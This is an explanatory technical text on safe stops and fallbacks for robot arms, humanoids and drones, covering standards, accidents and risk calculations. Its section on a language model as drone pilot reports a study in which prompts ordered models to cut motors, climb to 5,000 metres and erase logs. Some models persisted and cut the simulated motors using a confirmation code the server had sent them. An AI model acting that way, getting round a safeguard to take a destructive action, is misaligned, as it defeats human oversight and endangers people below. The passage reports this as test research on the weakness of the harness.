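A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, suits a bench where a worker interrupts the arm many times a shift. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that this lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switches. During the stop, sensors must keep detecting anyone in the zone, and a monitor must check that the arm stays still. Any arm movement triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop.

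None of the three stop categories provides the fallback for step 5 of the casting task, where the arm has to rise 10 centimetres if a hand appears beneath the casting. After a category 0 or 1 stop the motors have no power, and after a category 2 stop the monitor treats any movement as a fault. The arm therefore has to rise before it stops. An engineer can give the scanner an outer zone that triggers the rise and an inner zone that triggers the stop. If the rise takes 0.6 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost a metre in that time, so the outer zone has to start at least that far outside the inner one. The rise is only as reliable as the software that controls it, unless the engineer makes it a safety-rated function too.

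### Protective, emergency and normal stops

In a protective stop, a light curtain or scanner detects someone and automatically stops the arm. An emergency stop needs a person to press a button, usually because the protective devices missed something. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, while a protective stop can be category 0, 1 or 2.

ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the robot standard that covers complete applications, requires both a protective stop and an emergency stop. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the standard sets a higher default reliability level for the protective stop. This makes sense because workers depend on the protective stop every time they reach into the zone, while the emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button.

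The 2025 edition also requires a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example. This stop must not release the load unintentionally. IBF Solutions adds that a normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A task planner can use the normal stop to pause work, but it should not be able to reset a protective or emergency stop, because that decision should be made by someone who can see whether the cell is empty.

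### What must happen before a restart

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which summarises a US government accident record, the worker watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker entered the area of one robot, which moved downwards and struck the worker's head, causing fatal injuries.

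The restart was deliberate, and the operator knew about the repair. Two good cycles were evidence that the sensor worked, but they made it no safer to walk in. Watching first protects the operator even less if the robot plans its own actions, because its third cycle may differ from the first two.

There are two safer ways to test a repair. Everyone can watch from outside with the protective devices active, so that anyone who enters stops the robots. If someone has to be inside, the robot should run in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres a second, while that person holds an enabling device. This three-position switch allows movement only in its middle position, so the robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, both of which are likely reactions to fright.

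In other accidents, nobody intended the robot to move while a person was inside. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered an enclosure to work on a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A coworker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the 18-year-old died, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*.

Clearing a fault can restart a robot too. In 2016, 20-year-old Regina Allen Elsea entered a robot station on a stopped assembly line in Alabama to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA describes another accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signaled the robot to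 resume, and the robot struck the worker.

A stop is weaker protection than lockout, in which workers switch off every energy source and secure each switch with a padlock. Everyone who goes in fits their own lock, so nobody can restore the power until the last person has come out. OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics* describes a plant where opening the gate turned the robots off but did not lock out their energy. When an employee freed a jammed arm, this tripped an electric eye, and the robot moved, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease.

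Before a stopped cell runs again, five things should happen:

1. Someone finds and removes the cause of the stop.
2. Someone checks that the whole space is empty, including places hidden from the control panel.
3. A person resets the stop from outside, at a control that nobody can reach from inside. The reset only permits a restart and must not cause any movement.
4. A person gives a separate start command.
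5. The software discards its old movements, takes new readings and tests the next step's preconditions.

After a category 2 stop, the robot may resume without steps 3 and 4 if sensors confirm that nobody is in the space. This is reasonable at the casting bench, where the scanner covers every place a person could stand. It would be dangerous in a large cell where someone could kneel behind a machine, out of the scanner's view.

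### Sharing the space: ISO 10218:2025

Fences and lockout keep people away from a moving robot, but a collaborative application lets them share its space. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, used to cover these applications separately. ISO moved its content into the main standard in February 2025, as reported in The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The new edition took over three techniques:

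- Hand guiding: a worker steers the arm directly while holding down a control, and the arm carries the weight. It moves only while the worker presses the control.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors measure how close people are, and the arm slows down and then stops before anyone can touch it. A safety-rated function must check that the arm really keeps to the lower speed.
- Power and force limiting: the arm may touch a person, but only gently enough to avoid injury. It is either too light and slow to do harm, or it has sensors in its joints that stop it on contact.

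Earlier standards listed the monitored category 2 stop as a fourth technique, although designers could use it only with one of the others. Many applications combine separation monitoring with force limiting. The arm works fast while nobody is near, and when someone approaches, it slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Class I is for very weak robots, which have to meet lighter control requirements, and the edition includes a maximum-force test for this class. Most robots are in Class II. Low power alone doesn't make an application safe, though. OSHA warns that a robot that lifts only 3 kilograms can be part of a very dangerous application.

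The scope of part 1 excludes hazards from "handling loads the nature of which can lead to dangerous situations", such as molten metal, acids and radiating materials (ISO, 2025). The same reasoning applies to a solid casting at 300 °C in the casting cell. The arm's compliance with part 1 doesn't ensure that the worker won't be burned, so the engineer has to deal with the heat when designing the cell.

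### How far away the person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance between the person and the robot. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it from how far each could move before the robot has stopped:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

- vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) is how far the person moves, at speed vₕ, during the system's reaction time Tᵣ and the robot's stopping time Tₛ.
- vᵣTᵣ is how far the robot moves, at speed vᵣ, before it starts to brake.
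- B is the robot's braking distance. If it slows evenly, B = vᵣTₛ/2.
- C is how far a body part can get past the edge of the monitored zone before the sensor detects it.
- Zₕ and Zᵣ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the last three terms add up to 0.20 metres. These inputs are illustrative. A real design needs measured stopping times and the sensor's own data.

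| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 0.5 m/s, stops in 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| Robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m | 0.5 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.05 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.09 m | 0.78 m |

The person's movement makes up most of each distance, as in the safety shield's calculation. Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by 31 centimetres, and about half of that comes from the shorter stopping time, which gives the person less time to approach.

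At the higher speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the minimum distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. With the vision-language model that took 2.3 seconds per judgement in Park and colleagues' tests, that distance would be 6.81 metres.

The 0.20 metres of allowances are realistic only if the sensor detects hands. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and a person can lean forward and reach most of a metre beyond their feet. At the casting bench, a designer who overlooked this could set a distance that protects the worker's feet but lets a hand reach over the tray.

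### How hard the robot may press

Where contact is possible, the limits depend on whether the person can move away. In clamping, which the standards call quasi-static contact, the robot presses a body part against something fixed, such as a hand against the tray. In brief (transient) contact, the robot pushes an arm that is free to move. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for each part of the body, including these:

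| Body part | Clamping | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 300 N |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limits are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. Designers have to prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat, even within the limits. ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes the limits, so engineers should take their values from that edition.

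The same specification gives a formula that turns a force limit for brief contact into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and mₕ and mᵣ are the moving masses of the body part and the robot. The specification assigns a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and an upper arm a mass of 3 kilograms and a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre. A robot with an effective mass of 8 kilograms, including its load, may hit a free hand at up to 1.37 m/s and a free upper arm at up to 1.17 m/s.

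A hand resting on the tray can't move away, so the calculation must use the robot's full 8 kilograms. Keeping the force below 140 newtons throughout limits the speed to about 0.18 m/s, without accounting for the push of the motors. The arm therefore has to lower the casting much more slowly than it carries it through open space. OSHA advises measuring the forces and pressures for every expected contact, because a calculation like this is only a starting point.

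ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for pressure, since the same force does more damage on a smaller area. A casting that presses on a hand with 140 newtons over 4 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 35 newtons per square centimetre. On a raw edge with an area of a fifth of a square centimetre, the same force exerts 700, well above the roughly 200 to 300 that the specification allows for most of the hand. The castings in this cell have raw edges because the worker hasn't trimmed them yet.

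Researchers at the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot arm strike samples such as lamb tissue with sharp tools, including a screwdriver and a knife. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into the soft tissue, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*.

### When standing still does harm

In July 1984, coworkers found a 34-year-old die-casting operator in Michigan pinned between the back of a robot and a steel safety pole installed to limit the arm's movement. The robot had stalled but kept pressing on him, and he died, according to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985).

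Cutting power to the motors may not free a clamped person, because the brakes then lock the arm in place. It is better for the arm to back away a few centimetres along the path it came by, since that space was clear a moment earlier. It must do this while it still has power. If the arm has already lost power, people need a way to release the brakes by hand, and something has to support the arm so it doesn't sink further onto the person.

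Coworkers also have to be able to use the release without delay. Michigan State University investigated a death in which a robot had pinned a worker against a press. An employee told police that backing the robot off by hand required a code. In another case from the university, coworkers could not reposition the robot with its hand-held control. A release control should need no code, and everyone who works near the robot should practise using it.

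A robot arm may be holding a load when it stops. Many grippers work with compressed air, and one that loses its grip when the air or power fails will drop the load during a stop meant to protect someone. A gripper with a spring that keeps the jaws closed avoids this, but it will also keep hold of a trapped finger, so it needs a manual release. If the arm still has power, it can lower the load onto a clear surface after checking that nobody is underneath.

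If the load is hot, stopping the arm can prolong a burn. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a 2019 case in which a robotic arm pinned an employee against a heated mould. A stopped arm can also leave hot metal within a worker's reach. The casting cell therefore needs a shielded holding position that the arm can reach from any point on its route, and the arm must move there while the person is still far enough away. If it can't get there safely, it should hold still and sound an alarm.

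A stopped robot can also block the way out. An arm might stop across the only gap between the bench and the wall, or a mobile robot might stop in a doorway during a fire. The engineer can check every position along the route and change the layout or limit the arm's range if any of them would trap someone. A mobile robot can move slowly to a marked parking space if the way there is clear. If it has no power, people should be able to release its wheels and push it aside.

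These alternatives should take effect before an emergency stop is needed. Once someone presses the button, no software should override it to move the arm, so the gripper's spring and the manual brake release have to work without power.

### Humanoids fall when the power goes off

A humanoid on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. A category 0 stop makes it fall, and so does a category 1 stop once the power goes off, unless the robot has first reached a stable position. To stand still safely, it needs a category 2 stop, which works only if the battery, motors and balance software keep working. Other machines are usually designed so that losing power leaves them in a safe state.

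Some humanoids weigh nearly 90 kilograms, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If a robot 1.8 metres tall tipped over like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 m/s

or 26 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by a humanoid. That is weak evidence of safety, because these robots are only beginning to enter workplaces and some of them still work behind barriers.

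One option for a humanoid is to sit down before the power goes off, so that it has a much shorter distance to fall. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work close to people. If the robot detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or waits. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

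However, if the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s comes 2.6 metres closer before it has finished. The robot therefore has to start early, and it needs power until it is seated. Agility's chief technology officer described the computer behind these functions as part of a safety case that the company was still building. Agility plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027, so evidence from everyday use will take longer.

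Fall planning is for cases where the robot can't stay upright or sit down in time. Software uses the robot's tilt and joint speeds to estimate whether it can recover, and controls how it falls if it can't. Neura Robotics takes this approach with its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, Neura's founder told Mint, it collapses onto itself, which should keep it from toppling across the floor. This is the manufacturer's description, and it doesn't include figures for how often the method works.

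Much of the research on falling aims instead to protect the robot's own head, joints and sensors. A fall that spares the robot can still injure someone. For example, an arm stretched out to soften the landing could hit a person beside the robot. To protect people, the software also has to detect where they are and direct the fall away from them. It can't do this after a complete loss of power, so the joints would need springs or dampers that let the robot sink slowly.

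A humanoid upper body on a wide base with three or more wheels stays upright without power, so the ordinary stop categories work. This design can't climb stairs, and it can still tip over if it brakes hard while holding a heavy load high. Robots that balance on two wheels fall without power, just as legged robots do.

The remaining option is to keep people out of reach. Agility's earlier robots at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint. The barrier has to allow for a fall as well as normal movement. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres high, so if it fell with its arms raised, its hands could land about that far from its feet.

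An Agility safety engineer who leads the international standards project on balancing robots recommends proving their safety in closed work cells first, then in shared spaces, and only then in close interaction with people. ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"* reports him as saying that these robots will inevitably fall and that the essential thing is to protect people when they do. Agility sells to factories, but the argument holds for any manufacturer because a factory can control who enters and train its workers, while a home may contain a baby or a pet.

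### The draft standard for balancing robots

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It is meant to fill a gap in existing standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

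Work on ISO's safety standard for humanoids was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Publication is planned for around May 2028. ISO lists the text as a committee draft, and TecnoAndroid reported in September 2026 that the committee was still reviewing it. ISO's member countries will vote on it later, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes the aim in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* as defining safe outcomes and leaving manufacturers to choose the technical means.

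Even the finished standard will leave gaps. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or a restaurant. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a separate part 2 will later cover building it into an application. Like ISO 10218-1, the draft also excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal, so a factory that wanted a humanoid to carry hot castings would have to work out for itself where the metal would go if the robot fell.

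## Safe fallbacks for drones

Unlike a factory arm, a multicopter (a drone held up by several propellers) falls when it loses power. Hovering drains the battery, so the drone can stop and wait for help for only a few minutes. Every fallback ends with the drone on the ground, and much of the design work goes into deciding where it should come down.

### Six options and what each one needs

The autopilot is the onboard software that keeps the drone stable and carries out commands. It usually runs the fallbacks too, acting as the simpler controller does in runtime assurance. It can only use fallbacks that the drone's working hardware supports.

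| Fallback | What the drone still needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover (or circle, for a fixed-wing drone) | A position, full lift, spare energy | The battery runs down |
| Return to launch | A position, a safe home point, energy for the whole way | The drone hits something on the way |
| Divert to another site | A position, a site chosen in advance | The site is occupied |
| Land now | Enough thrust for a controlled descent | There is a road or a person below |
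| Parachute | Enough height for it to open | The wind carries the drone away |
| Cut the motors | Nothing | The drone falls at full speed |

Hovering, or circling for a fixed-wing drone, makes sense if the problem is likely to pass. In February 2025 the ground station of a fixed-wing drone at Lydd airport in England lost power. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the drone flew a holding pattern until the crew had set up emergency communications and could fly it home. A multicopter has less time to wait. At 400 watts it uses 6.7 watt-hours (Wh) a minute, or 4.4 Wh while a language-model planner takes 40 seconds to make a decision.

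Returning to launch can be risky because it often begins with a climb to clear trees and houses. CHIRP's *DUASFB 14 September 2025* (2025), a bulletin from a British scheme for confidential safety reports, mentions a drone that apparently started an automatic return and climbed into overhead power lines. It also describes a recurring problem of pilots losing track of what the automation will do next.

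A parachute slows the fall but can't steer. If it opens at 60 metres and the drone sinks at 5 m/s, the descent takes 12 seconds, and a 10 m/s wind carries the drone 120 metres sideways.

Cutting the motors needs no working sensors or propellers, so it is the last resort when nothing else responds, but it is also easy to trigger by mistake. In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca drone shut down in flight as it approached a site next to a hospital in Coventry. The AAIB attributes this to a software bug combined with a backup pilot's controller that had been left in the "disarm" position since before take-off. A precondition for take-off could have been that the controller's switch was not set to "disarm".

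The right fallback also depends on the step. If the parcel drone returned to launch while lowering its load into the garden, it would drag the parcel and line across the fence. If a child runs out, the drone should stop the winch and hover. It can continue once the garden is clear, but if time runs out first, it should reel in the line before flying away.

### First and second choices

The table below gives reasonable defaults for a delivery multicopter. The second choice applies when the first is impossible or hasn't worked within a set time.

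| Trigger | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link to the operator | Hover for a set time, such as 30 seconds | Return to launch on a route checked before take-off |
| Low battery | Return to launch while the energy still covers the trip | Divert to a site within reach, or land now if there is none |
| Lost satellite position | Hold position by camera, if the drone has that ability | Land now |
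| Motor failure | Land now on the remaining motors, if they can keep the drone level | Parachute |
| Geofence breach | Brake, then go back inside by a route clear of other forbidden zones | End the flight: land, or cut the motors if the drone no longer obeys |

A drone that loses its satellite position loses most of its fallbacks. Without another way to measure its movement, it can't fly home, and if it tries to hover, it drifts with the wind. A 5 m/s wind carries it 300 metres in a minute.

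Several triggers can occur together, so the checks have to keep running during a fallback. A drone that hovers because it has lost its link still needs to detect when its battery falls to the minimum charge needed to fly home. A later fault should not switch the drone to a milder fallback than the one already under way.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, software that lets a language model command a drone. DroneServer's automatic fallbacks involve no model. The drone returns to its launch point when the battery falls to 25% or when it breaches the geofence, and lands when the battery falls to 10%. The autopilot handles a lost link by itself.

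### When 50 watt-hours is not enough

A fixed percentage is easy to test and explain, but it ignores distance and wind. The energy a drone needs to get home is

E = P·d / (3600·(v − w)) + L

where P is the power in watts, d the distance in metres, v the airspeed, w the headwind (both in m/s) and L the energy for landing in watt-hours. Suppose the drone is 3 kilometres from home, flies at 15 m/s through the air, draws 400 watts and needs 8.3 Wh to land.

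| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to get home | Energy, including landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m/s | 200 s | 31 Wh |
| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 300 s | 42 Wh |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 600 s | 75 Wh |

A trigger at 50 Wh, which is 25% of a 200 Wh battery, works in the first two cases. In the third, the drone has 41.7 Wh for the flight itself, which lasts 375 seconds. It covers about 1.9 kilometres in that time, so it has to land 1.1 kilometres short of home on whatever is there. The trigger stops being enough at a headwind of 7 m/s.

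On the outward flight, with the same 10 m/s wind behind it, the drone covers the 3 kilometres in two minutes and uses about 13 Wh. If a planner used the same figure for the return, its estimate would be too low by a factor of five, even before counting the energy needed to land.

The better trigger recalculates E every few seconds and sends the drone home when the remaining energy falls to E plus a reserve. With a 20% reserve, the drone in the third case turns back at 90 Wh. This calculation needs an estimate of the wind, which the autopilot can get by comparing its speed through the air with its speed over the ground. The reserve is needed because the wind may change during the flight home. If the headwind reaches 15 m/s, the drone can't make progress toward home, however large its battery is.

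### Choosing where to come down

A drone that can't reach home may still be able to reach another good landing site. With 50 Wh left in the 10 m/s wind, a field 2 kilometres downwind takes about 17 Wh to reach, including the landing, and one 1.5 kilometres to the side takes about 23 Wh, so the nearest site doesn't always take the least energy.

Landing-site planning compares candidate sites by the risk of the site and of the flight to it. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, do this for a Cessna 182, a small passenger plane, whose engine has failed near Washington, D.C. Their software divides the airspace into 9,000 cells and counts how much recorded air traffic passed through each. It adds helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aeronautical charts. A search then builds a descending path to the landing site step by step, giving priority to steps that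 spend little time near busy routes and pass over few people.

The planner took 2.9 seconds on average on a laptop when it calculated only the risk in the air. That is fast enough for a low battery, since the parcel drone flies less than 50 metres in that time, but far too slow after a total loss of lift, because a falling object drops about 41 metres. A drone should therefore always have a current landing site in memory, much as Thumm and Althoff's robot arm always has a checked stop available.

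The method would need other changes for a small drone. A multicopter can't glide, but it can land vertically on a patch of ground the size of a parking space. Tekaslan and Atkins also assume that at least one site is within reach and that the wind is steady and known. Their population density map is fixed, and such a map may rate a park as almost empty on an evening when thousands of people are there. The drone still has to check the site with its camera before the final descent, while it has enough energy left to reach a second one.

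### 105 logic flaws in two autopilots

All these fallbacks rely on the autopilot doing what its mode display shows. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots. Such flaws make the drone do the wrong thing without crashing the software, so standard bug detectors miss them.

The search used three language-model agents. The first read extracts of the code that followed a single command through the autopilot, and proposed possible flaws. The second wrote a test for each one and ran it in a simulator. The third read the flight log to see whether the predicted behaviour had occurred. Of 428 suspected flaws, 235 needed hardware that the simulator didn't have. The log check ruled out 46 of the remaining 193, and two human experts rejected another 40. After the team merged two pairs of duplicates, 105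 flaws remained.

| Category | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty handling of command inputs | 57 | The autopilot accepts a circular fence with a negative radius |
| Inconsistent internal state | 29 | One module has paused the flight and another has not |
| Departures from the command protocol | 11 | PX4 reads a setting for leaving a waiting point as a compass heading |
| Safeguards not applied | 8 | Some commands skip the geofence check |

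These numbers don't measure how often drones fail, because many of the flaws appear only when a drone receives an unusual command at an unusual moment. The true number of flaws is probably higher, because the log-reading agent recognised only 19 of 25 known faults in a separate test, and the simulator lacked some hardware, including the winches and grippers that parcel drones depend on. In one flaw the team confirmed, ArduPilot accepts latitude 0, longitude 0 as the place to put down a load, but later treats the same numbers as "no place given" and starts the delivery wherever the drone is.

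Three of the flaws affect fallbacks directly. All three are in PX4, and Liang and colleagues demonstrated them in simulation, without a real aircraft.

In the first, the operator changes the drone's home point during a flight, and the new point lies inside a no-fly zone. PX4 doesn't consistently compare the new home with the active zones. The change has no effect until the drone switches to return-to-launch, perhaps because the battery is low. It then heads for the stored point and flies into the zone. The operator may have forgotten the change by then. Similarly, PX4 doesn't reliably recheck a loaded mission when a no-fly zone is added. In both cases the remedy is to repeat the check whenever the destination or the zones change, and again when the fallback starts.

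In the second case, the operator sends a pause command. One part of PX4 records the pause and the display changes to "Hold", but the navigation module can still be using the previous target, so the drone keeps flying towards the next waypoint. An operator who paused the flight to avoid a crane would see "Hold" on the screen while the drone continued towards the crane. As with the gripper, the check needs a measurement. Ground speed should be close to zero within a few seconds of the pause.

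The third flaw occurs in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. Wind pushes the drone into the zone ahead, and the recovery rule moves it backwards. It overshoots into the zone behind, and the same rule moves it forwards. Each correction is reasonable by itself, but together they can keep the drone shuttling between the zones until someone takes over or, presumably, the battery runs out. A recovery rule should pick a target outside every zone, and the drone should land once it reaches a limit on repeated recoveries.

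Altitude can cause a related problem because many commands give height relative to the home point. If the operator changes the home altitude during a mission, PX4 can fly to a height calculated from the old value but check for arrival using the new one. The drone then stays near the waypoint and never registers that it has arrived. Ramos Silva and Burke found the same hazard in their own code, which on five occasions mixed up reference heights and turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground.

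### When a language model is the pilot

A language model may work with data that is many seconds old. A drone flying at 15 m/s that was over a field 40 seconds ago could now be 600 metres away, above a school. DroneServer treats the model as an untrusted commander. When the drone's position and status data are stale or missing, the server still accepts commands that reduce the drone's energy or recover it, including landing, holding and returning to launch. It rejects commands that add energy or start a new movement, such as arming the motors, taking off, flying to a point or starting a mission.

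A drone with less height and speed can do less damage, so a mistaken landing is usually better than a mistaken take-off. But landing may still put the drone on a motorway. Returning to launch can add energy at the start, when the drone climbs, and is allowed as an exception only because it counts as a recovery. It is reasonable when a poor link has made the server's data stale, since the autopilot still has its own fresh readings. If the drone itself has lost its position, the autopilot has to refuse the return and land.

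Cutting the motors needs separate treatment because it is the most dangerous way to remove energy. DroneServer lets the model land or return the drone immediately in an emergency, but requires a confirmation code before it cuts the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke tested this with prompts that ordered the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server rejected the climb and every forged code, but some models kept trying, followed the legitimate confirmation procedure and cut the simulated drone's motors. The code was supposed to restrain the model, but the server had sent it to that same model. The team suggests adding a second step outside the model's channel, such as approval by a person, but has not built it yet.

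Fixed limits worked better. In 110 trials in which the model was told to fly 50 kilometres away, no simulated drone left its permitted zone. The server checks its own geofence as well as the autopilot's, in case someone has switched the autopilot's off.

The fallbacks also have to work when the model is unavailable. In one simulated flight, researchers terminated the client program midway through a long survey, and the drone kept flying because its flight plan was stored in the autopilot. When a language model supervised the same survey, six of nine scored trials failed.

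### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, a show with 500 drones began over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some drones collided soon after take-off, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the accident in September 2026.

The errors came before take-off. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of the final report, the pilot had entered a centre point about 5 metres off and a heading about 7 degrees off. Together these errors moved the show about 18 metres closer to the audience. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The geofence was also wrong because the laptop still had the old margin of 5 metres, which the operator, Sky Elements, had reduced to 1 metre as its standard twelve days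 earlier. The larger margin let a stray drone travel further before it crossed the fence.

Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to independently verify the centre, the heading, the fence and the data on each drone. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show, after which all but two drones showed green on the status display. The crew removed those two. Green meant that a drone was ready to fly, but a drone could have shown green even if the show was set up in the wrong place. A better precondition would compare the planned centre with a surveyed marker on the ground.

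The geofence could do little once a drone was out of control. FOX 35 News' *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy reached up to 66 miles an hour (about 30 m/s) before it crossed the fence. At that speed, a drone covers 5 metres in 0.17 seconds. It weighed about a kilogram and was still moving at about 20 m/s when it hit him. Only distance from the audience protects people from such a drone, and the wrong centre and heading had reduced that distance by 18 metres.

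The pilot let the show continue after losing control of 43 drones. He told the NTSB that pausing took several steps and that bringing the other drones back through each other's flight paths seemed more dangerous. He may have been right, as the remaining drones landed without incident, but the swarm had no fallback that he trusted. Drones that each have a safe way down can still collide when they share airspace, so a swarm needs a recovery plan for the whole group.

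Sky Elements accepted the findings and told FOX 35 News that it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification, larger safety zones and locked settings. Sky Elements Drones' January press release, *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026), adds that the company's updated permission allows a second certified pilot to do verification checks remotely. A remote checker can catch a wrong number in the settings, but needs a picture or a measured position to notice that the drones are standing in the wrong place.

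In a British accident with the same type of drone, the motor cut-off worked as intended, but the drone still landed outside the empty safety area. During a 540-drone show in Durham in March 2025, it climbed off course to 196 metres because of wrong position and altitude estimates, possibly caused by vibration from a worn motor. It left the geofence, and its motors cut out automatically. The AAIB reports that it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety area, which extended 60 metres around the show.

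### Amazon's MK30

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had at least four publicly reported crashes in service since October 2025. The press accounts mention no injuries and include no official finding on the cause, so identifying which check failed still requires some inference.

In two of the four cases, the drone hit a cable as it climbed away after a delivery. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, a propeller caught an overhead internet cable, the motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said this was not a crash. FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) describes the descent as a built-in "safe contingent landing", meant to bring the drone down immediately in unexpected situations.

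The other cable strike happened in Huntington Woods, Michigan, in autumn 2026. The customer noticed that the drone was under a wire before it rose and hit the wire. The drone lost a propeller, struggled to fly and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. A preliminary report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, adds that the drone became entangled in power lines.

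The fallback worked in Waco, but in both places the drone started to climb without clear air above it. Either it didn't check for overhead wires or the check missed a thin cable. A sensible default would be to leave by the path it came down, because that path was clear a minute earlier.

The other two crashes involved larger obstacles. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon told reporters it had found no fault in the drones and had introduced extra visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions, according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. A crane that arrives overnight won't be on any map, so the drones needed to detect it themselves. If the first drone had time to send a failure record, the planner could have closed the route to the second. In February 2026, an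 MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) gives no cause.

The FAA and the NTSB opened investigations into the crane collision. The FAA is also investigating the Waco and Huntington Woods cases. The NTSB declined to investigate Waco and had not decided about Huntington Woods when that accident was reported. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so accidents like these are rare per flight. But a wire over a back garden is an ordinary obstacle, and two similar strikes within about a year suggest that the contract for the climb should include a separate precondition for wires.

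### What regulators require

European regulators, including Britain's, use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) to authorise riskier drone flights. It comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first defines an operational volume, which is the space for the planned flight plus a margin around it for fallbacks. A ground risk buffer surrounds that volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down inside the buffer.

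The containment rules concern the land and airspace beyond the buffer. Broadly, the operator has to show that no failure likely to occur in the drone's lifetime will take it out of the operational volume, and that the flight will end at once if it does leave. Where the neighbouring area is more sensitive, for instance because crowds gather there, no single failure may take the drone past the buffer. This requirement is hard to meet if the autopilot and the geofence share one position estimate, so the usual solution is a separate receiver and a separate way to end the flight.

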